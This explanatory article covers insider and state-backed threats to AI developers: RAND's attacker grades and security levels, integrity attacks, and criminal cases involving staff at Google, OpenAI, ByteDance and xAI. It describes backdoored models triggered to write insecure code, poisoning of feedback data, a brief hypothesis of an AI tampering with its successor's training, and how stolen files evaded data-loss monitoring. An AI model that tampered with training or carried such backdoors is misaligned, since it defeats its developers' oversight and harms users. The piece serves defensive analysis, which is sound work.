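# Insiders and State-Backed Attackers Against AI Systems: How the Threat Differs from Conventional Cyber Defence

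## What is there to attack in an AI developer, and how does ordinary cyber defence work?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text, images and code, and can then write, translate, program or answer questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A rival or a foreign government could save much of that money by stealing a finished model. It might also want to damage or secretly alter the model, because government agencies have begun to use such systems for intelligence analysis, software development and military operations.

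### What the weights are

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by the strength, or weight, of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes the total on in slightly altered form. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. Training software gives the model an example, measures the error in its prediction, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. The software repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

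Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. No programmer chose these numbers, and nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them, as an engineer could with a program. But whoever holds the file can run the model and change it. For this reason, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, treats the weights as the main target. Apart from the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its units connect), which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Those figures are two years old, but the gap between training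 and running costs is so wide that the case for treating the weights as the main target hardly depends on the exact amounts.

### From raw data to a working product

Developers and hired data workers begin work on a model by gathering text, pictures and code from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a standard format. The company then holds a dataset and the code used to filter it. Staff and data workers can alter both. Commercial data suppliers can also do so less directly, as can anyone who publishes a web page that the collection software later picks up. RAND notes that a developer has less exclusive control over training data than over its other assets.

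Pre-training follows and gives the model its broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips and others rent them, which brings a provider's staff close to the machines. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout the run, so many versions of a valuable file exist well before the model is finished.

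Pre-training produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training turns it into something a customer would want. Developers train it further on selected examples, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters judge some outputs, while others, such as answers to mathematical problems, can be checked automatically. Most post-training data comes from private sources. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with AI systems, concludes that an attacker usually needs access inside the company to corrupt this data, whereas an outsider can try to corrupt pre-training data by posting material publicly.

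Engineers next combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search, filters that block harmful requests, and tools that let the model take actions on a computer. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the system around it. Nearly all the added software is conventional code, open to conventional attacks.

When the system goes into service, the weights sit on the servers that answer requests. Customers usually use the model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a question and returns an answer without handing over the weights file. The operations engineers who keep the servers running have much more direct access to that file. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes guarding any one copy pointless. Companies also use models internally, sometimes without outsiders knowing how.

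After release, companies collect user feedback and use it to train the model again, which gives outsiders another way to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a group of users could get a model to give slanted answers and then rate those answers "thumbs up", hoping that the company will train on them.

Developers accumulate know-how at every stage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, excluding weights and raw datasets. An insight may be a trick that a researcher can explain in a few sentences, or a training procedure that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. It can be in source code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, often all at once.

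Weights and know-how also differ in who needs them. Many employees run the model every day, but RAND observes that few of those uses require being able to read the whole weights file. Far more people need the details of the architecture, including researchers trying to improve the model and engineers trying to make it run faster. A company can therefore restrict access to the weights without stopping much work, but restricting access to the know-how is harder.

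### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm under three headings. One is confidentiality, which means that secrets stay secret. An attacker who copies a developer's weights breaches confidentiality, but the developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft.

Integrity means that data and systems stay free of unauthorised changes. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model violates its integrity. The model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose, perhaps a particular phrase or signs of a particular customer's software, and then does what the attacker wanted, such as writing code with security holes.

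Availability means that a system works when people need it. An attacker can disrupt availability without stealing or altering anything, for example by flooding a data centre with traffic until it can no longer serve its customers.

The three headings have legal weight in the United States. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a security incident from a 2014 federal law. The definition covers any event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as well as breaches of law or security policy. One incident can fall under several headings. For example, criminals who deploy ransomware often copy a company's files before locking them, which harms both confidentiality and availability.

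Banerjee and Aarne think confidentiality, integrity and availability get very unequal attention in AI. Companies have a commercial reason to protect availability, because an outage immediately costs them revenue. Confidentiality has attracted growing effort, but they judge integrity neglected. They are arguing for more work on integrity, so they may be overstating the neglect. Their explanation is still plausible, since customers notice an outage immediately, while a well-made backdoor causes no problems they would see.

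### The standard defences and what each takes for granted

The guidance by Nelson and colleagues for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts defensive work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three go on all the time and cover setting policy, working out where the organisation is exposed, and putting safeguards in place. The last three deal with attacks that get past the safeguards.

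Experts disagree about how well standard cyber defence suits AI. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) hold that established security practice cannot by itself fully meet the threats around leading AI systems. They drew their priorities from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if others adopted the paper's recommendations. RAND catalogued the ways of stealing a model's weights and expected most security experts to be familiar with the majority of them. Both views can be right, because a defence has to suit what it protects as well as the attacker's method, and each of the standard defences rests on assumptions made for other assets.

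**Access control and least privilege.** A computer system verifies a user's identity, typically with a password and a second proof such as a hardware key, then looks up what that user may open. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the permissions their job requires, so one stolen password or dishonest employee exposes only a small part of the system. For model weights, RAND proposes that staff work through an interface that lets them run the model but resists copying. To set permissions this narrowly, managers must know in advance what each job requires, which is easier for a payroll clerk than for a researcher whose next idea may come from a colleague's project. Permission checks also cannot stop attackers from using credentials they obtained by deception or found exposed, or detect whether an authorised user has bad intentions.

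**Patching.** Software contains mistakes, and some of them let a stranger run commands or read files. Once somebody reports such a flaw, the vendor writes a correction, called a patch, and customers install it. Many break-ins exploit flaws that already had a patch the victim hadn't installed. Patching can't protect against a zero-day, a flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has found yet. AI developers run large amounts of ordinary software and need to patch it like anyone else. But patching assumes that the fault is in an identifiable piece of code that an engineer can rewrite. As Banerjee and Aarne point out, programmers write explicit instructions for conventional software, while a model learns its behaviour from data. An engineer therefore can't fix an unwanted behaviour in a model by correcting a faulty line of code.

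**Code review and file hashes.** In code review, a second engineer reads a proposed change before it enters the product. This relies on a competent reader being able to tell from the code what the program will do. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and altering even one bit produces a completely different string. A developer can record the hash of a checkpoint, sign the record with a cryptographic key, and compute the hash again later to find out whether anyone has edited or replaced the file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this against what they call a model swap, in which an intruder trains a corrupted model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. The check cannot detect corruption that was already in the file when the developer recorded the hash, such as corruption introduced through the training data.

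**Monitoring.** One kind of monitoring compares files and network traffic with signatures, which are traces of known attacks. Another learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at departures from it, such as a login from an unexpected country or an unusually large transfer. The weights of leading models run to terabytes, which in RAND's view makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Engineers can also detect a saboteur who adds random noise to the weights during training, because the model's error jumps compared with earlier checkpoints. But signatures work only if somebody has seen the attack before and shared what they saw, and alarms for unusual behaviour work only if misuse looks different from normal work. Misuse is therefore hard to detect when an employee reads documents that she is entitled to read.

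**Incident response and recovery.** When prevention fails, a response team establishes what happened, contains the damage, removes the intruder and restores the affected systems, often from backups. When NIST published the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues report that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. This work depends on somebody noticing the attack and on having a clean earlier state to restore. After a denial-of-service attack, there usually is one. After a theft, the developer can repair its own systems, but the thief keeps the copy. After tampering, the developer needs to know when it began to tell which earlier versions are clean. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, an AI company discovers in the late 2020s that its coding model has carried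 a backdoor for nine months, and its customers have to suspect every piece of software they updated in that period.

Security teams expect individual measures to fail, so they put several in an attacker's path, a practice called defence in depth. The layers have to cover different kinds of attack. Those in RAND's catalogue range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and even thorough patching does not prevent bribery.

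### Insiders, states, and insiders who work for states

An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, such as an employee, a contractor or someone at a vendor. Insiders can skip much of what an outside hacker has to do because they already have a valid account and building pass. They may also know where the company keeps its valuable files and where its monitoring is weak. Insiders at different ranks have different advantages. Banerjee and Aarne observe that executives can often override security controls and justify unusual access as business need, while junior engineers handle training data and weights directly and attract less attention. An insider acting alone has only one person's access and skills, and risks prosecution.

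A state-backed attacker, meaning an intelligence service or a group that a government directs, funds or shelters, usually starts outside and has to find a way in. The most capable operations in RAND's grading of attackers last for years and may cost up to $1 billion. They also use tools that the state built for earlier targets, so one more break-in costs far less than it would if the state had to build those tools from scratch. State-backed attackers also have what RAND calls "legal cover". A criminal hacker has to worry about the police at home, whereas an intelligence officer works with the government's permission and may be able to use its power to intercept communications. But exposure harms a state's diplomatic relations and may provoke retaliation, and a service with few zero-days may not want to use one on a minor target.

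The two threats combine when a state acquires an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and seduction among the methods, along with candidate placement, in which the attacker sends its own person through the company's hiring process. The state then has a genuine account inside the company, and the insider has professional direction from a state that is willing to wait. A company can check an applicant's work history, but it is much less likely to discover that a foreign intelligence service has approached a current employee. This helps explain why Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories and help build personnel vetting suited to them.

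## Who are the attackers, and how capable are they?

An AI developer has to decide which attackers it means to stop before choosing its defences. RAND (2024) offers a common vocabulary for that decision, sorting attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them.

### Five grades of attacker

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
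|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access to sensitive systems | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
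| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

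The grade applies to each operation rather than to the group that runs it. A hacking group that makes an opportunistic attack on a low-priority target is running an OC2 operation, and the same group may reach OC3 when it commits ten people for months. The budget ceiling rises unevenly, by a factor of ten from OC1 to OC2, a hundred to OC3, ten to OC4 and a hundred to OC5. An operation costing $50 million therefore exceeds the OC4 ceiling and counts as OC5, although its budget is only a twentieth of the OC5 ceiling.

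RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. It doesn't show how it reached that number, but the order of magnitude is believable. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though some were probably smaller than OC4. It also cites Christopher Wray, then FBI director, who implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Wray was speaking to the congressional subcommittee that handles the FBI's budget, so he had a reason to choose a large figure. But even a tenth that many hackers would fill 175 teams of 100.

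How often a state can attack matters as much as the size of each operation. A state can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so an AI developer might hope that some other target ranks higher. With 100 or more OC4 operations a year, a state can attack a leading AI developer without ranking it near the top of its list of targets.

### Five grades of defence

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by the leading cyber powers.

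RAND expects an SL4 defence to hold usually, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. It had good reason for caution, as it thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, partly because developers would first have to create some of the necessary tools. It also thought that nobody could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice.

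RAND also lists a benchmark for each level, its estimate of the minimum set of measures needed. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. The required number of independent security layers doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4, and again to eight at SL5. RAND wants this much redundancy because it expects states to hold many zero-days, any of which might defeat a layer without warning.

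A company can meet the benchmark for a security level without meeting the definition. It could install every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang through one forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server. RAND says its lists are not a compliance regime, and a developer that announces a security level is predicting which attackers it can stop as well as describing its equipment.

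### How RAND arrived at the grades

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials, security specialists from industry, and current and former staff of AI companies. Only two specialised in insider threats. The researchers listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and scored each from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and 5 means more than 80 per cent.

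The experts first gave estimates, then commented on draft scores, and some met in workshops to argue about them. Many offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The researchers discarded an expert's claim that an attack was infeasible when they knew of real cases.

RAND then used the scores to assign defences to security levels. Defences against an attack route begin at the lowest level where attackers of the matching grade score above 1 on that route. For finding and exploiting a single zero-day, the scores from OC1 to OC5 are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, so the defences begin at SL2. RAND treated this rule as a starting point and adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts.

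An attack with a score of 1 can still be likely to succeed if the attacker tries repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.2, the top of the range for a score of 1, five attempts give a 67 per cent chance. However, RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. It also assumed in most cases that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security. The scores therefore don't measure how likely a well-defended developer is to have its weights stolen.

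The experts behind these numbers largely agreed about OC1 to OC3, and about purely digital attacks, where there are many public cases to learn from. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about spying that relies on people. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

More interviews might not settle this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, anyone who counts published cases will underestimate states. But outsiders can't check the testimony, and people who have spent careers around the most serious attacks may overestimate how common they are. Most of the experts also commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate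 on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score may therefore mean that everyone agreed with it, or that nobody who looked at it knew much about that route.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ran a similar exercise for research ideas with 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They used the same five attacker grades unchanged, so their work doesn't test the grades. Some experts from ordinary cyber security questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly considered them essential. The pooled result therefore depends on how many of each group the organisers invited.

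The grades help ensure that two people who say "state attacker" mean roughly the same thing. The scores reflect what informed people believed in 2024, and I would not read them as measured frequencies, especially at OC5.

### Where an insider belongs on the scale

A lone insider has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but RAND puts both in OC3 because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The defensive measures overlap only partly, so the SL3 benchmark contains both sets. The grouping therefore reflects what defence costs and gives little indication of how strong the attackers are. It also leaves a gap at SL2, which doesn't cover insiders even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

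The grouping is harder to defend once a state stands behind the insider. RAND's own scores for three ways of acquiring one, given here as chances of success, show why:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying or persuading an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Threatening an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
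| Getting a trained agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

On these figures, the most capable OC3 attackers are about as good at bribery and extortion as a state on an ordinary operation. But RAND puts the chance of planting an agent above 20 per cent only from OC4 upwards, so by its rule for placing defences, protection against planted employees starts at SL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for research ideas. They use technical barriers to limit how much any one employee can access at their fourth level and require government-style clearance for staff at the fifth, though they concede that clearance is still an imperfect defence.

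RAND grades operations, so the sensible reading is that an employee directed by a state gets the same grade as the operation he works for, which is OC4 for routine espionage and OC5 for a top priority. On that reading, OC3 covers people who act alone or for a criminal group.

A company can't tell whether an insider is acting alone or helping a government. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide whom he works for and make up a cause to suit the target. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive might hear that she is helping transparency, and one who thinks AI is moving too fast might hear that he is helping to slow it down. Either could believe that no government is involved. A developer that considers its insider problem solved at SL3 may still face an employee with professional help, because SL3 prepares it only for one acting alone.

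Putting all attackers on one scale also creates a problem. RAND defines each grade as having all the capabilities of the grades below it, so an OC4 operation counts as having whatever a senior researcher has. In practice, the state must first recruit that researcher, and until then she may be able to open in a minute a file that 100 outside professionals can't reach in a year. RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification and advises readers to adjust it to the attackers they expect.

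### What attackers want and what holds them back

Model theft appeals to the widest range of attackers. A rival state gains the model's abilities, and a criminal gains something to sell or hold to ransom. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, notes that a thief saves more than the published cost of training, because that figure leaves out much of the cost of talent and infrastructure.

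Sabotage mainly makes sense for a rival state. There are precedents outside AI, such as the Stuxnet operation, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the Triton malware, which targeted industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne considered sabotage of AI models unlikely at the capability levels they were writing about, because they saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI, and AI was not yet central to weapons development. Both conditions could change quickly, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend preparing early.

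Covert influence means making a model serve someone other than its users, for example through a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, use the term "integrity attacks" for sabotage and covert influence, and rank the likely attackers as follows.

States are the most likely attackers because they have the strongest strategic motives, the most resources and a record of similar operations. Insiders are moderately likely to attack, since they have access and know the systems, but they risk prison. Terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try, though their limited skills would push them towards crude methods such as planting material in public data. Criminals are unlikely to try because there is little money in it. A gang could in theory bias a model that investors rely on and trade on the result, but it would have to predict how the model's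 advice moved the market and avoid the attention of regulators, which makes ransomware an easier option.

Banerjee and Aarne also include an unusual possible attacker, an AI system that has developed its own goals during training and tampers with the training of its successor. They judged that the models of the time probably could not do this but might soon be able to, and this judgement is likely to become outdated sooner than their others.

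The ranking is the authors' assessment, with no probabilities or structured survey of experts behind it. It also counts an employee recruited by a foreign service under both states and insiders, so we can't tell from it how much of the insider risk comes from states. The order is still reasonable for integrity attacks, but criminals would surely rank higher for theft.

Fear of exposure restrains states more in some operations than in others. A recruiter who hides his employer has less to lose if the target reports him. RAND notes that an armed break-in is easier to trace to its source. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret. Defence is much harder for a developer whose own government's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it at home.

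Insiders fear prosecution, but the law has a gap. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but otherwise prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The two know of no court that has tested whether that second act covers an employee who corrupts a model using her authorized access. The threat of prison also doesn't stop everyone. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America, and the FBI's Robert Hanssen claimed he spied purely for money.

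Executives are a special case because they can override security controls and may influence the internal reviews that are supposed to catch misuse. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a period of sudden technical progress, when a chief executive might be tempted or pressured to make a very powerful model secretly loyal to himself. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as evidence of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. Those cases show that senior people can deceive regulators and investors for years, but none involved tampering with an AI model, so they support the general worry about unaccountable power more than the specific prediction about secretly loyal models.

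RAND's scale has no obvious place for an insider who controls the budget and can dismiss the head of security. Insider status alone would suggest OC3. The most relevant measures in RAND's benchmarks appear only at SL4, which calls for vetting investors and others in positions of influence, and for a security team with the authority to refuse when other parts of the company want to compromise on security.

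## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

The two best-documented cases are American criminal prosecutions. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's designs for AI supercomputers, and Abdulrahman Alfozan is awaiting trial for allegedly recording meetings at OpenAI. Companies have also accused departing staff of taking files, and both ByteDance and xAI have blamed people who worked for them for tampering with their AI systems.

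### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Google described him as a junior employee when prosecutors charged him (Los Angeles Times, *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, 2024), but he could open confidential documents about the data centres where Google trains and runs its large AI models.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, an engineer copied more than 2,000 pages of Google documents to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include any model weights. Prosecution witnesses testified that the documents would let a competitor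 "skip huge parts of the design process", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

He pasted text from internal files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google ran data loss prevention software, which checks for confidential material leaving a network, but the uploads did not set off an alarm, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. A new PDF has a different hash from the original file and carries none of its hidden labels, which probably helped him avoid detection. He was also uploading to a Google service, and traffic from Google's offices to Google's cloud is unlikely to have looked unusual.

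Meanwhile, by June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors argued that while raising money, he uploaded more documents when investors wanted more technical detail.

Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. He was exposed three days later, 19 months after his first upload, when Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Security staff reviewed surveillance footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China, according to the indictment as reported in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). Badge records alone would not have shown that someone else was using his badge.

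Ding's lawyers argued that Google had hardly treated the documents as secrets. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made part of the content public. This was a serious defence, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to guard it. The jury rejected it on every theft count. But a company can meet this legal minimum while falling far short of least privilege. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 indictment listed guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors among Google's precautions. These keep strangers out but do little to stop an employee from copying what he can already read.

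Whether Ding was also a spy is still disputed. In January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Their evidence included his application to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing power, and evidence that he hoped to work with two state-controlled entities.

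On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence of what Ding knew or intended when Ding copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to the talent plan in late 2023, months after the copying ended, so the application is weak evidence of his earlier intent.

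On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Employees considering a similar theft can now take this sentence into account, although Ding has also lost his career and may have to leave the United States.

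The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, as the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, as The Straits Times reported in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

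The State Department can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so its accusation doesn't show that anyone in China used the documents. Ding's lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, which is compatible with the theft verdicts. They now describe Zhisuan as defunct.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The case against Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, concerns spoken conversations more than files. On 30 September 2026, company staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and relations with governments, and Alfozan had no permission to take part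 in those meetings. On that account, OpenAI had applied least privilege to the room, but the recorder bypassed it.

Staff put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room. It contained a second recorder, his wallet and his identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. In a statement reproduced by Information Age, OpenAI said its own AI models had helped trace the device to him. Investigators would probably have identified him anyway from the footage and the wallet.

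Prosecutors allege that AI tools also helped with the preparation. They say that between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan asked these tools about OpenAI's meeting rooms, where outside partners usually met staff, and which meetings a particular room would host that day. Somebody using his wife's chatbot account asked how to build a recorder and operate it remotely. An employee once had to ask colleagues about room bookings, and they might have wondered why he wanted to know. He can now ask an assistant connected to company calendars instead, but the assistant can log his questions, and investigators have the questions in this case.

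OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover what people had said in the conference room.

In later court filings, prosecutors described a larger operation. They said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on Alfozan's laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying *Financial Times* reporting. They also alleged that he uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, made AI transcripts, sorted them by date and photographed a confidential partnership document, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

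Investigators dated the installation of the recorder to about 28 September, so staff found it within two days. But in these filings, prosecutors now say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks that month. If they are right, OpenAI missed the recording for weeks, even though it found one device quickly.

The alleged link to Saudi Arabia rests on prosecutors' claims that Alfozan was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, and repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. Some of this can be explained innocently. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was regularly present where Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia do business, and the minister had attended a round table he hosted. The recordings are harder to explain, though they don't show whether he made them for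 anyone else.

Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, a much narrower accusation than the publicity suggests, and faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or trade-secret theft. He has pleaded not guilty. One of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed how limited the charge was, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint. His defence has since portrayed him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far.

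Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he thought Alfozan might flee. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Tse then ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The prosecution's two statements can both be true, because Alfozan could have had the material without stealing it, but they leave its theory of the case unclear. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, and the defence plans to ask for a delay.

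### Staff who leave, and staff who disclose

An employee can also carry know-how to a competitor in the same city. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a civil suit against a former engineer in a federal court in California, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot Grok before leaving for OpenAI. As a competitor of OpenAI, xAI has a commercial interest in making the loss sound serious. According to Mint, Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over similar claims about poached employees and confidential files.

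Such disputes are hard to classify. Courts can order someone to return a file, but engineers change jobs often and cannot forget what they have learned.

Some insiders disclose information for reasons other than money or a new job. According to Information Age, OpenAI recently fired three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and reports suggest that they had passed it to an outside AI safety organisation. If so, their motive may have been closer to a whistleblower's than a thief's. A company's monitoring software would record much the same activity in either case, because whistleblowers and thieves both send confidential material to someone outside.

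### Tampering at ByteDance and xAI

Two companies have reported that someone inside changed a system rather than taking something from it. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Rumours spread on Chinese social media that the interference had affected 8,000 chips and caused losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial services and main language models were unaffected. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance had reason to understate the damage in public and overstate it in court, so neither account is a reliable measure. Still, the allegation implies that an intern had enough access to disrupt a training run.

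The Grok incidents happened after training. A chatbot's operator gives it a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives with each user's question. Changing the prompt changes the model's answers without altering its weights. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it.

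In another incident, on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

These conventional remedies suit the problem. A prompt, unlike a set of weights, is readable text, so a second engineer can spot and delete a bad line. The remedies work less well if the person making the change has authority over the reviewers. Outsiders have only xAI's word that nobody senior approved either edit. The first shielded the company's owner from criticism, and the second concerned a subject he had often posted about.

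### What these cases can and cannot tell us

Ding took documents and Alfozan allegedly took conversations, but prosecutors have not accused either of taking weights. This fits RAND's observation that far more employees need the designs than need to read the weights file. Guarding only the weights would not have prevented either case. These cases don't show that weights are safe from insiders, since a successful copy might leave no trace.

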